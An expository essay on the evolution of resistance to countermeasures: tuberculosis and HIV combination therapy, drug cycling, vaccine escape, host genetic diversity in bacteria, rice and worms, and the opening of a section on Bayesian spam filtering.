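Tuberculosis is the standard example. David (1970) measured how often the bacterium mutates to resist each drug in *Probability Distribution of Drug-Resistant Mutants in Unselected Populations of Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. The rates per bacterium per generation were about 2.6 in 100 million for isoniazid, 3 in 100 million for streptomycin and 2.3 in 10 billion for rifampicin. A patient with active lung disease has between 10 million and 10 billion of these bacteria, according to Nguyen, Contamin and colleagues (2018) in *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance*. The table follows the traditional calculation, which uses the mutation rates as the fractions *a* and *b*.

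| Drugs | Resistant bacteria in a population of 10 million | In a population of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Isoniazid | 1 per 4 patients | 256 per patient |
| Rifampicin | 1 per 440 patients | 2 per patient |
| Isoniazid and streptomycin | 1 per 130 million patients | 1 per 130,000 patients |
| Isoniazid and rifampicin | 1 per 17 billion patients | 1 per 17 million patients |

Before taking the first pill, a patient with a severe infection almost certainly has some bacteria that resist isoniazid. Either adding rifampicin or treating the infection while it is small seems to remove the danger of resistance.

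The true odds are much worse than the table suggests, because a mutation rate includes only new mutants. Resistant bacteria also divide, so their share grows over many generations. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) cites an early study in which about 1 in 88,750 bacteria resisted streptomycin before treatment began. If the same share resisted a second drug, a patient with 10 billion bacteria would have about one that resisted both. With a third such drug, about one patient in 70,000 would have a bacterium that resisted all three.

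*Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) models this growth directly. A bacterium can acquire one mutation and leave thousands of descendants, any of which can acquire the other. Double resistance is therefore more likely than the product of the two mutation rates, which is only the chance of acquiring both mutations in the same division. The immune system also kills bacteria throughout the infection, so a population that reaches a given size has gone through more divisions, and had more chances to mutate, than if none had died. In the model, a patient has on average about 5,000 isoniazid-resistant bacteria at diagnosis. If each divides once more, and 3.3 in a billion divisions produce rifampicin resistance, the chance of a bacterium resistant to both drugs is about 1 in 60,000.

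Colijn and colleagues estimate, counting all the bacterial divisions, that a doubly resistant bacterium arises before treatment in one of every 3,000 to 20,000 patients. Many of these bacteria die before they divide, which lowers the risk at diagnosis about tenfold. Earlier calculations had put the risk at 1 in 10 million. Combining drugs still helps a great deal, but with millions of new patients a year, these odds imply that some will have doubly resistant bacteria before they take any drug.

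### From streptomycin to triple therapy

Streptomycin was the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis, and Britain's Medical Research Council tested it in a randomized trial published in 1948. Crofton, one of the doctors who ran the trial, recalls it in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). In the first six months, 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of 52 who had only bed rest. In the next six months, another 8 patients died in the streptomycin group and another 9 in the bed-rest group. Crofton saw patients improve and then often get worse as their bacteria became resistant. The council had planned six months of daily treatment but stopped after four.

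Streptomycin quickly selected for resistant bacteria in patients. In one study, 1 in 88,750 bacteria from patients' sputum were resistant at the start, and the resistant share could reach 1 in 367 after five weeks of treatment, an increase of about 240-fold.

The council's next trial added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS). After 120 days, 70 percent of patients on streptomycin alone had resistant bacteria, compared with at most 9 percent of those on both drugs. The dose of PAS also mattered. Taking 5 grams a day was enough to help patients recover, but 41 percent of them had streptomycin-resistant bacteria after five months, compared with 7 percent of those taking 20 grams. A dose that seems adequate because patients are recovering can therefore be too low to prevent resistance to the other drug.

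Isoniazid, introduced next, also failed quickly when used alone, with resistance in 70 percent of cases after three months. Doctors regarded its combination with streptomycin and PAS as the first cure, and relapse rates were as low as 4 percent in some groups of patients treated for one to two years. The modern four-drug treatment dates from the early 1970s. It cured more than 98 percent of patients in trials, and Nguyen and colleagues put its worldwide success rate for new patients at 83 percent after almost five decades of use.

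HIV medicine went through much the same change in the 1990s. *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021) recounts that nearly all patients on the first HIV drugs developed resistance within six months. Triple therapy followed in 1995. Each of the three drugs can shrink the virus population by itself, so a mutant that resists one drug should still decline under the other two. The new treatment turned a fatal disease into a chronic one and also protected people who had not yet caught the virus. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) reports that in Germany, resistance to the oldest class of HIV drugs became less common among newly infected people after the switch.

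### How combinations fail

The multiplication rule assumes that resistance to one drug is independent of resistance to the other. Cross-resistance breaks that assumption. If a fraction *c* of the bacteria have a single change that defeats both drugs, then

expected number resistant to both ≈ N × (a × b + c)

As a made-up example, suppose one bacterium in a trillion has a single change that defeats both isoniazid and rifampicin. Such a change is far rarer than resistance to either drug alone. But among 10 billion bacteria, it raises the expected number resistant to both drugs from about 6 in 100 million to 1 in 100, and *a* and *b* then hardly affect that number.

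Doctors choose HIV drugs so that a mutation against one does not defeat the others, as *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* explains. Before 1995 they had little choice of drugs, and some patients took two or three from the same class. Resistance evolved quickly in almost all of these patients. The main mutation that defeats lamivudine, one drug in that class, also gives some resistance to another, abacavir.

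A single drug can sometimes make resistance rare, as a combination of drugs does. D-cycloserine, a tuberculosis drug, blocks two enzymes that the bacterium needs to live. *Comparative fitness analysis of D-cycloserine resistant mutants* found that resistance arose in roughly 1 in 100 billion cell divisions, hundreds of times more rarely than resistance to rifampicin and thousands of times more rarely than resistance to isoniazid. This may be because the drug has two targets, or because very few mutations can defeat it.

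Even drugs without cross-resistance protect each other only where and when all of them are present. In one trial of a triple therapy for HIV that included lamivudine, 79 of 327 patients had resistant virus within two years. Of those, 35 had virus resistant to one drug (always lamivudine), 36 to two and only 8 to all three. The virus was evolving resistance one step at a time, although the other two drugs should have stopped it after the first step.

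Feder, Harper and colleagues consider two explanations. When a patient misses doses, the drugs leave the body at different speeds, and for a while only the longest-lasting one remains. Drugs also differ in how well they reach places such as the brain, so only one of them may be acting on the virus there. In either case, resistance is most likely to evolve to the drug that lasts longest or reaches furthest, because that drug is left working alone. The remedy is to improve the drugs it is combined with. When doctors replaced one of lamivudine's partners with a drug that lasted longer and penetrated better, the share of patients with resistance fell from 24 to 6 percent.

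In simulations of 1,500 patients under each explanation, missed doses produced resistance in the right order, but almost all of it appeared in the first year. Real patients continued to develop resistance after five years or more of successful treatment. Poor penetration reproduced this slow, continuing pattern, but only for lamivudine. Both processes probably matter, and neither model accounts for all the data.

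In tuberculosis, some drugs barely reach the bacteria inside cavities in the lung. *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* describes patients whose treatment for resistant tuberculosis had failed. Only a minority of the damaged areas in their lungs had been exposed to just one drug. Resistance increased more generally where several drugs were present at low concentrations. Combining drugs is therefore not enough to prevent resistance if too little of them reaches the bacteria, as the trial with different doses of PAS suggested.

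Some patients given the standard combination under direct observation still develop resistance. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of 1,671 patients whose bacteria were susceptible to four first-line drugs at the start. In 62 of them, or 3.7 percent, the bacteria acquired resistance during treatment, and more than half of those cases involved two or more drugs. Resistance to two or more drugs was therefore about a hundred times as common as even Colijn and colleagues calculate for a perfectly treated infection, though some of the patients may have caught a new, resistant strain.

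Making sure patients take their pills helps limit drug resistance. In the early 1990s, nearly 20 percent of tuberculosis cases in New York City were resistant to multiple drugs. The city expanded a program that sent workers to watch patients take their medicine every day, from fewer than 50 patients in 1983 to more than 1,200 in 1994. It also improved infection control in hospitals, shelters and the city jail. Cases fell overall, and resistant cases fell faster. Because the city made these changes together, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

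Drugs can also fail one after another over decades, as the toxins in rootworm-resistant corn did. *Evolution of Mycobacterium tuberculosis drug resistance in the genomic era* reports that a highly resistant strain in Tugela Ferry, South Africa, gained its resistance mutations over 50 years, roughly in the order doctors introduced the drugs. Doctors added each new drug to a treatment that had already become less effective.

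### Combining, mixing and cycling

Doctors can give every patient several drugs together (combining), give different drugs to different patients (mixing), or switch a whole hospital or country from one drug to another at intervals (cycling). Combining mainly prevents resistant variants from arising, while mixing and cycling mainly slow their spread.

A simple model shows how mixing works. Suppose a share *m* of infected people take a certain drug, the drug reduces transmission of susceptible microbes by a share *s*, and resistance reduces a microbe's transmission by a share *c* in everyone. On average, susceptible microbes transmit at a rate of 1 − ms and resistant ones at 1 − c. Resistance therefore spreads only if

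m × s > c

Suppose a drug halves transmission and resistance makes a strain 10 percent less transmissible. If 30 percent of infected people take the drug, then m × s, the share treated times the reduction in transmission, is 15 percent. This is more than 10 percent, so resistance spreads. If doctors divide those patients equally between two drugs, m × s is 7.5 percent for each drug, and resistance to either one declines.

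Cycling gives nearly the same result in this model. Over two rounds of transmission, one with the drug and one without, resistant microbes decline by 4.7 percent relative to susceptible ones, compared with 5.3 percent under mixing. Both strategies work only if resistance reduces a microbe's fitness. If that reduction, *c*, is zero, resistance spreads wherever anyone uses the drug, and mixing only slows it.

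While both drugs work, combining them does better than either strategy. But if resistance to one drug is already common, the combination works like a single drug given to 30 percent of infected people, and resistance to the remaining drug spreads. Under mixing, only 15 percent would take that drug, and resistance to it would decline. Using more drugs is not always enough to prevent resistance. When many countries replaced the malaria drug chloroquine with a pair of drugs, sulfadoxine and pyrimethamine, resistance to the pair evolved quickly.

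For cycling to work, resistance must fall while a drug is out of use. Pennings collected evidence on how often this happens, with an intentional emphasis on successes:

- In Vietnam, more than 80 percent of malaria parasites resisted piperaquine. After the country replaced the drug in 2020, resistance fell almost to zero in a year and a half.
- Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, and resistance took about ten years to fall substantially.
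- British doctors reduced prescriptions of sulfonamides, an old class of antibiotics, by 98 percent during the 1990s. Resistance in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* was still high in 2004.
- A Swedish county used 85 percent less of the antibiotic trimethoprim for two years, with only a minor effect on resistance.

A hospital that switched drugs every few months would be relying on a much faster recovery than most of these. Results from hospital studies are mixed. A meta-analysis that Pennings cites found that prescribing fewer fluoroquinolones could reduce resistance in some bacteria, but it found no such effect for two other important groups of antibiotics. Few studies covered those groups, and in some of those studies doctors had not reduced their use of the drug.

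Resistance may persist because it does the microbe little harm, or because later mutations have removed the harm. Bacteria can also carry several resistance genes on one piece of DNA, so using one drug preserves resistance to another. In these cases, suspending a drug's use does little good, and hospitals have to limit the spread of resistant strains directly. American veterans' hospitals improved screening, isolation and hand washing, and the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* resistant to the antibiotic methicillin fell from 57.7 percent in 2007 to 44.6 percent in 2019.

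Sometimes resistance to one drug makes a microbe more sensitive to another, an effect called collateral sensitivity. It is the opposite of cross-resistance, and it would make mixing and cycling more effective. A microbe that resisted drug A would do especially badly in patients who took drug B, so using B would reduce resistance to A faster than just stopping A. Malaria parasites in South America may be an example. A new mutation made them susceptible to chloroquine again, and the same mutation may help them resist piperaquine. Pennings notes that it is unclear whether the absence of chloroquine or the presence of piperaquine favored the mutation.

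Resistance to one drug may raise or lower sensitivity to others. Researchers have found these collateral effects in several species of bacteria and in cancer cells, according to *The evolution of antibiotic resistance is associated with collateral drug phenotypes*. Evolution does not reliably follow the same path each time, so a doctor who relies on collateral sensitivity is assuming that the patient's bacteria will become resistant through a mutation that also makes them more sensitive to another drug.

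### Vaccines that pathogens evaded

If Kennedy and Read are right, the few vaccines that pathogens have evaded should act late, have only one target, or both. *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018) examines six suspected cases and how much protection remained.

Marek's disease, a viral infection that causes paralysis and tumors in chickens, is the best-documented case. Before the first vaccines in 1970, outbreaks often killed entire flocks. The vaccines prevented illness, but the virus could still infect vaccinated birds, multiply to large numbers and spread. It therefore had many chances to mutate and benefit from partial resistance, much as bacteria do in a patient who starts a drug late. Outbreaks in vaccinated flocks began within a decade, and the virus undermined two generations of vaccines. The strains from these outbreaks also cause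 more severe disease in unvaccinated birds.

Even so, vaccinated chickens infected with the new strains did better than unvaccinated chickens infected with the old ones. The share of birds American inspectors rejected at slaughter for signs linked to the disease kept falling. Later vaccines have brought the disease under control, though the virus still circulates.

*Yersinia ruckeri*, a bacterium that infects farmed trout and salmon, may not be a case of cross-resistance, though it first seemed a clear one. After outbreaks in vaccinated fish, researchers found strains that had lost their flagellum, the tail that bacteria use to swim. Four lineages had each lost it through a different single mutation, and in 2017 Kennedy and Read suggested that one such mutation defeated many immune attacks at once. They were more cautious in their 2018 review. Protection comes almost entirely from antibodies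 against the cell wall, which does not necessarily differ between strains with and without a flagellum, and experiments have found no consistent difference in how well vaccines work against the two.

The hepatitis B vaccine produces immunity almost entirely against one site on the virus, just nine amino acids long, and several single mutations can change that site enough to escape. As expected, mutants appeared soon after vaccination began. But their prevalence has remained stable or declined in vaccinated populations, and one of them failed to infect vaccinated chimpanzees. Kennedy and Read suggest that the mutants may have failed to spread because they grow or transmit poorly, or because a mutant able to escape one person's immunity cannot escape another's.

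Pneumococcus is a bacterium that can cause pneumonia and meningitis. It has more than 90 types, which differ in their outer sugar coat. The first vaccine of its kind for children targeted seven of them. One targeted strain escaped the vaccine by acquiring the genes for a different coat from an untargeted strain, which removed all the vaccine's targets in one step. Types the vaccine did not cover also became more common. But total cases of serious disease continued to fall, and a version covering 13 types, introduced in 2010, prevented about 30,000 further cases in its first three years.

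Kennedy and Read do not count the rise of types a vaccine doesn't cover as resistance, since the vaccine still works against the types it targets. That is reasonable for a theory about mutation, but it makes vaccines look somewhat more durable than they are in practice.

The change in whooping cough vaccines is the closest thing to an experiment on the number of targets. Concerned about side effects, health authorities replaced the original vaccine, made from whole bacteria, with one that contained only a few of the bacterium's proteins. Strains that lacked one of those proteins, pertactin, then became more common in several countries at about the same time. Doctors find them more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones. These strains outcompete ordinary ones in vaccinated mice but lose to them in unvaccinated mice. The new vaccine may also be worse at preventing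 infection and transmission, which makes it hard to separate the effects of timing and targets. It is also unclear how much these strains contributed to the return of whooping cough, which other causes might explain entirely.

These cases broadly fit the theory, but they are few, and Kennedy and Read identified the missing features after the vaccines had run into trouble. Selection bias could also explain part of the contrast with drugs. Scientists have struggled to make vaccines against HIV, hepatitis C and malaria, whose targets vary greatly, so the vaccines in use may be mostly those against pathogens that were unlikely to escape. Kennedy and Read respond that their two features could explain which vaccines succeed in development. If so, the theory is harder to test using successful vaccines alone.

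The six cases give firmer evidence that vaccine resistance usually did limited damage. In the four diseases with suitable American records (hepatitis B, pneumococcus, whooping cough and Marek's disease), illness never returned to its pre-vaccination level. But drug resistance can remove a drug's entire benefit for a patient.

### Measles and influenza

The measles vaccine has remained effective for decades, and researchers have proposed several explanations specific to that virus. One is that measles mutates unusually slowly, but later measurements showed a rate similar to that of related viruses. Another is that changes to its proteins would make it spread less well. Kennedy and Read doubt that this is enough to explain the vaccine's success, because mass vaccination should eventually favor a virus that escapes the vaccine even if it spreads somewhat less well.

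A third explanation is that measles proteins stop working if they change much. Experiments show that they tolerate fewer changes than influenza proteins, but measles can still escape single antibodies in the laboratory, so its proteins are not completely fixed. The limits on change and the large number of targets probably reinforce each other, because a virus that needs several escape mutations at once is much less likely to escape if each one is rare or harmful.

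The biologist Angela McLean argues more generally that vaccines against measles, polio and smallpox have lasted because they imitate the immunity that follows natural infection. These viruses had failed to evade that immunity for thousands of years before anyone made a vaccine.

Influenza, by contrast, evolves to escape the immunity people gain from recovering from it, whether or not anyone is vaccinated. Manufacturers therefore update the vaccine regularly to match the strains in circulation. Each version works only briefly, so lasting protection depends on replacing old versions with new ones. Some researchers hope to avoid these updates with vaccines that produce antibodies against parts of the virus that rarely change. Kennedy and Read warn that viruses can rapidly escape such antibodies too, and expect the number of targets to matter for these vaccines as well.

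They also warned in 2018 that resistance could become more common if new vaccines used single proteins or failed to stop transmission. Many of the COVID-19 vaccines introduced from late 2020 present only one protein, the coronavirus's spike, and vaccinated people can still catch and transmit the virus. Within about a year, the Omicron variant was infecting large numbers of vaccinated people, although protection against severe illness held up better. Manufacturers have since updated these vaccines too.

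Updating a vaccine is harder than changing a drug. A doctor can switch drugs when a patient's infection proves resistant, but a population needs immunity to a new variant before it arrives, which may require vaccinating millions of people again.

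## Diversity in immune systems and host populations

Differences between people's immune systems already give some protection against escape variants, which is useful because vaccinating millions of people again is slow. Kennedy and Read compare these differences to giving different drugs to different patients, because an escape variant has an advantage in only some of its hosts. Diversity among hosts can also protect bacteria from viruses and crops from fungi, and in those cases researchers can change the mix of hosts and measure the result.

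Some of the differences between people's immune systems are inherited. The genes of the major histocompatibility complex (MHC) encode proteins that pick up fragments of other proteins inside a cell and display them on its surface. Immune cells called T cells inspect the fragments and kill the cell if they recognize one as foreign. Each MHC protein can hold only fragments that fit its groove, so a person's MHC genes determine which parts of a virus their T cells can detect. A person has at most six versions of the main proteins that display these fragments, three from each parent, but the human population has thousands.

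A virus can escape one person's T cells if a mutation stops a viral protein fragment from fitting that person's MHC proteins. HIV often evolves this way. The mutation may have no benefit in someone with different MHC genes, and some of these mutations then disappear because they slow the virus's growth.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane argued in 1949 that a small biochemical difference could make a host much more resistant to a microbe that had adapted to its species. Individuals of a rare type would therefore have an advantage. *Genetic Diversity in Host-Parasite Interactions* (Lively and Apanius, 1995) begins with this passage. The argument could explain why so many versions of the MHC genes persist. Pathogens would adapt to the common versions, and people with rare ones would do better until those became common too. But a person with two different versions of a gene can also display more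 fragments than a person with two identical copies, which would favor variety even if pathogens never adapted. These two explanations are hard to separate in people.

### How many types stop an escape

A pathogen's reproduction number is the average number of new infections that each infected host causes while almost nobody else is infected. If it is below one, the pathogen dies out. Let R₀ be the reproduction number in a population without resistance. Now suppose that the population consists of k equally common types of host, each resistant in its own way, and that a mutation defeats one type but reduces transmission by a share c. If hosts mix at random, only one in k of the hosts that the mutant reaches is a host it can infect, so its reproduction number is

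R = R₀(1 − c)/k

This is a special case of the model in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations* (Chabas, Lion and colleagues, 2018). The escape variant dies out if k is greater than R₀(1 − c), where c is the fraction by which the mutation reduces transmission. For example, if R₀ is 5 and the mutation reduces transmission by 10 percent, the variant dies out when k is greater than 4.5.

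| Types of host | Reproduction number of the escape variant | Chance that it spreads after infecting one host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 78 percent |
| 2 | 2.25 | 56 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33 percent |
| 4 | 1.125 | 11 percent |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 |

The last column is 1 − 1/R, because a rare mutant can die out by chance even when its reproduction number is above one.

More types of host also give the pathogen more targets. With five types, five times as many mutations would defeat one of them, but each mutant has only a one-in-five chance of reaching a host it can infect. These two effects cancel, so the outcome depends on whether the mutant can keep spreading afterwards.

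The types need to be about equally common. The reproduction number of an escape variant is R₀(1 − c) times the share of hosts it can infect. In this example, a variant that escapes the defense of a type making up 60 percent of the hosts has a reproduction number of 2.7. If the type makes up 10 percent, the number is 0.45. Individuals of a rare type are safer because a variant that escapes their defense cannot keep spreading.

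Hosts of the same type also need to be spread out. Relatives often live together, and farmers often plant one variety per field. Suppose a share φ of transmissions go to a host of the same type and the rest go to hosts at random. Then

R = R₀(1 − c) × [φ + (1 − φ)/k]

With five types and φ = 0.2, the reproduction number rises from 0.9 to 1.62. If φ is above about 0.22, no number of types can bring it below one.

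### Bacteria with 48 defenses

Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR-Cas, which copies short pieces of a virus's DNA into the bacterium's own genome. These pieces, called spacers, guide enzymes that cut matching DNA when the virus returns. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) found that a virus of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* died out within five days when the bacteria had working CRISPR systems, but survived until the experiment ended after 30 days when those systems were disabled. They had not expected the virus to die out so quickly, because a virus can defeat a spacer with a single mutation in the matching sequence.

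The researchers suspected that spacer diversity protected the bacteria. They isolated 48 strains that had acquired CRISPR immunity to the virus and made populations from 1, 6, 12, 24 or 48 of them in equal parts. Every strain appeared equally often at each level of diversity, so the more diverse populations did not have better strains on average. The researchers mixed each population with an equal amount of a competitor whose altered surface made it resistant to the virus, then added a billion virus particles.

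The virus remained abundant in 44 of the 48 single-strain populations, and in 43 it evolved to overcome the strain's immunity within two days. This happened less often in mixtures of 6 or 12 strains, and the researchers found no cases in mixtures of 24 or 48. The virus quickly died out in every population that contained all 48 strains.

When Van Houte and colleagues added escape viruses from single-strain populations to the 48-strain mixture, these viruses did better than the original virus, but their numbers still fell. A virus that defeats one spacer can reproduce in only about one in 48 of these bacteria, and the others destroy it when it enters them. To increase in number, it would need several mutations, which a shrinking population is unlikely to produce.

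A diverse population might also do well just because it is more likely to include one strain that the virus cannot beat. The virus never overcame five of the 48 strains, and three of those five had several spacers against it. To test this, the researchers compared the mixtures with their best single members. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50 percent when competing with the surface-altered bacteria, so one exceptional strain does not explain the whole benefit.

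Chabas and colleagues tested fewer types. They added about 300 viruses to each of 96 populations in which half of the bacteria were susceptible and the other half consisted of one, two, four or eight resistant types. The virus always multiplied, because it could infect the susceptible half, but it evolved escapes less often as the number of resistant types increased.

Other experiments varied the share of resistant bacteria, and escapes evolved most often when this share was intermediate. An escape variant gains little when few hosts are resistant, and when almost all are, the original virus reproduces too little to generate many mutants. Escape can therefore be most likely when a population is partly protected.

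### Rice fields in Yunnan and Niigata

Rice blast is a fungal disease that can overcome a single resistance gene within a few years. In Yunnan, China, farmers valued certain varieties of glutinous (sticky) rice that were highly susceptible to it. Zhu and colleagues (2000), in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, worked with farmers to plant mixtures of varieties in every rice field of five townships in 1998 and ten townships in 1999. They planted one row of glutinous rice for every four rows of a generally resistant hybrid (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2001). Blast on the susceptible rice was 94 percent less severe than in single-variety control plots, and its yield was 89 percent higher.

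Several things besides the variety of defenses could have contributed to the trial's result. Most neighbors of a glutinous plant were hybrids that the fungus could seldom infect, so the mixture greatly reduced the density of susceptible hosts. The glutinous plants were also taller than the hybrids and may have caught more light, according to a summary by ECHO, an agricultural development organization. ECHO also reports that some other combinations of varieties did not control blast.

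There is also some evidence that the fungus was specialized by host. The glutinous and hybrid rice in the trial belonged to different subspecies. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus*, which draws on later work in Yunnan's Yuanyang terraces, suggests that strains adapted to one subspecies were less able to infect the other. If the same was true in the trial, a strain that infected one type of rice may have failed on the other.

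Two years is too short to show durability. A better test comes from Niigata Prefecture in Japan, where farmers switched 94,000 hectares of the variety Koshihikari in 2005 to a mixture of nearly identical Koshihikari lines with different resistance genes. Local strains of the fungus could already infect 30 percent of the mixture but not the rest. Officials changed the resistant lines every two or three years, based on annual surveys of the fungus.

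Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, report that leaf blast occurrence averaged 46.1 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 9.5 percent from 2005 to 2019. Blast on the grain heads fell from 52.9 to 9.6 percent. No outbreak overcame the resistant lines. The whole prefecture switched to multilines at once, so there was no comparison area, and Ishikawa and colleagues also credit careful seed hygiene. The program regularly replaced lines as well as mixing them, so its success does not show that a fixed mixture would have lasted fifteen years.

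The susceptible 30 percent may have helped, somewhat as a refuge does for Bt crops. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that these plants kept the existing strains of the fungus dominant and so slowed the rise of new ones. The susceptible plants were of two lines, and the mix of strains changed as the k-types calculation would suggest. A strain that could infect only one of these lines, the one that made up 10 percent of the mixture, fell from 27.6 to 17.3 percent of the fungus in the first year. A strain that could infect both lines became dominant.

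Results elsewhere are usually more modest. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, combined 102 studies. In experiments, genetic diversity reduced parasitism (including disease) by about 50 percent in crops and 20 percent in other hosts. The effect may be larger in crops because breeders can choose varieties with known resistance, often due to single genes with large effects. Earlier reviews that Gibson and Nguyen cite found that mixtures of crop varieties increased yields by only 2 to 4 percent on average, and that some wheat mixtures had more stem rust than single varieties.

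In natural populations, Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. If parasites mainly attack the most common host types, they can make a population more diverse over time, so the places with the most parasites may also have the most diverse hosts.

### Hosts that keep changing

Pathogens can adapt more easily to a host population when its mix of host types stays the same. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, hosts and pathogens must keep evolving just to keep up with each other. This may explain why so many species reproduce sexually. Offspring that combine genes from two parents are more likely to have rare defenses that pathogens have not yet adapted to.

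Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen*, tested this with the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium that can kill it within a day. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which can fertilize their own eggs or mate with males. The researchers used worms that could only self-fertilize, worms that could only mate, and ordinary worms that could do either. They exposed five populations of each kind to a mutagen to create genetic variation, then kept them under three conditions for up to 30 generations:

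- One group had no contact with *Serratia*.
- Another met the same unchanging strain in every generation.
- The third met bacteria that could evolve. The researchers collected these from worms that had died within 24 hours and used them to infect the next generation, which selected for deadlier bacteria.

All five populations of self-fertilizing worms that faced evolving bacteria went extinct within 20 generations. Their death rate more than tripled in the first ten. Every other population survived. Worms that could reproduce only by mating were dying less often at the end of the experiment than at the start, even though their bacteria had also become more infectious.

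Among the ordinary worms, mating rose from about 20 percent of reproduction to more than 70 percent in eight generations, whether or not the bacteria were evolving. It then fell back to its original level where the bacteria stayed the same, but remained high where they kept evolving. This is strong evidence that the worms benefited from mating because the bacteria were changing. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from differences between worms, since mating also helps a population adapt by bringing useful mutations together.

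The result does not hold for every parasite. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, conclude that only very harmful parasites maintain outcrossing in their hosts. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, let the same species of worm coevolve with the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Males became less common because they were more vulnerable to it than hermaphrodites were.

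### Generalists, stepwise escapes and costs

Variety between hosts gives little protection against a pathogen that can disable what their defenses have in common. The 48 strains of bacteria had different spacers but the same CRISPR machinery, which some viruses can block with an anti-CRISPR gene. When van Houte and colleagues added such a gene to their virus, the virus persisted however diverse the bacteria were. It wiped out CRISPR-immune bacteria about as often in 48-strain mixtures as in single-strain populations, so k was effectively one for this virus. Similarly, computers that run the same software can share a weakness even if their owners configure them differently.

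A pathogen can also acquire escape mutations one at a time if each is beneficial by itself. In *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024) compared ways to use two spacers, A and B, in bacteria exposed to a virus. In one treatment, half of the resistant bacteria had A and half had B. In another, every resistant bacterium had both. A tenth of the bacteria in each population were susceptible.

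Viruses that could defeat both spacers appeared most often in the mixture, although no bacterium there had both. Two types of resistant bacteria were too few to stop the first escape. A virus that defeated spacer A could multiply in half of the resistant bacteria, and its descendants then had many chances to acquire the mutation against spacer B. Where every resistant bacterium had both spacers, neither mutation alone helped a virus. Each mutation arises about once in 3.6 million replications, so both would arise together only about once in 13 trillion.

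Putting a given number of defenses together in each host therefore worked better than dividing them among hosts. Single-toxin plants undermine two-toxin Bt crops for the same reason. The advantage of combining defenses depends on the absence of cross-resistance, and Gandon and colleagues' model also does not include gene exchange between viruses, which could combine separate escapes. Mixtures of hosts with different defenses did better in some earlier models because, over the long term, they can prevent pathogens with several escapes from spreading. Those models did not include the chance that a pathogen dies out while it is still rare.

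Maintaining variety also has drawbacks. Male worms cannot produce offspring by themselves, so making them can reduce a lineage's descendants by up to half. Farmers in Yunnan could easily separate the two kinds of rice because they harvested by hand, which would be harder with machines. In Niigata, buyers wanted rice that tasted like ordinary Koshihikari, so breeders had to cross each resistance gene into that variety and then cross the offspring back to it five to seven times. Seed for each new mixture takes two years to produce, so officials must choose the resistant lines before they know which strains of the fungus will be common when farmers plant them.

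## Email spam

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, usually to sell something or to defraud the recipient. An email provider can change a spam filter within hours, whereas breeders in Niigata needed two years to prepare seed for a new mixture of rice. But spammers can rewrite their messages as fast as providers can change their filters. Filters now keep most spam out of inboxes, although spammers have adapted to each new kind of filter. Some of the most damaging actions against spammers did not depend on reading their messages.

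### From keywords to probabilities

Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe". MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes two problems with this. Legitimate messages sometimes contain the same words, and spammers quickly switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe".

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules of this kind. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that looking for the word "click" would catch 79.7 percent of his spam and wrongly flag 1.2 percent of his harmless messages. The last few percent of spam was much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more of his real mail. He thought that for most users, losing a real message is about ten times as bad as receiving spam.

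Graham then turned to a Bayesian filter, a program that calculates from past mail how strongly each word indicates spam. He started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word appears b times in the spam and g times in the legitimate mail, its spam probability is

p = (b / 4,000) / (b / 4,000 + 2g / 4,000)

Doubling the count from legitimate mail makes the filter less likely to block mail. A word that appears 400 times in the spam and 20 times in the legitimate mail gets a value of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Graham limited all values to between 0.01 and 0.99.

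To score a new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. It treats them as independent pieces of evidence, so their odds multiply:

odds of spam = p₁/(1 − p₁) × p₂/(1 − p₂) × …

score = odds / (1 + odds)

The filter blocks a message that scores above 0.9. A short message might have only three informative words: "promotion" (0.99), "guarantee" (0.976) and "prices" (0.936), with probabilities from Graham's own mail. Their odds are 99, 41.1 and 14.6, which multiply to about 59,500 to 1. The spammer could then add three words that were rare in Graham's spam: "describe" (0.01), "example" (0.034) and "quite" (0.031).

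| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Score |
|---|---|---|
| promotion, guarantee, prices | 59,500 to 1 | 99.998 percent |
| + describe | 601 to 1 | 99.8 percent |
| + example | 21 to 1 | 95 percent |
| + quite | 0.66 to 1 | 40 percent |

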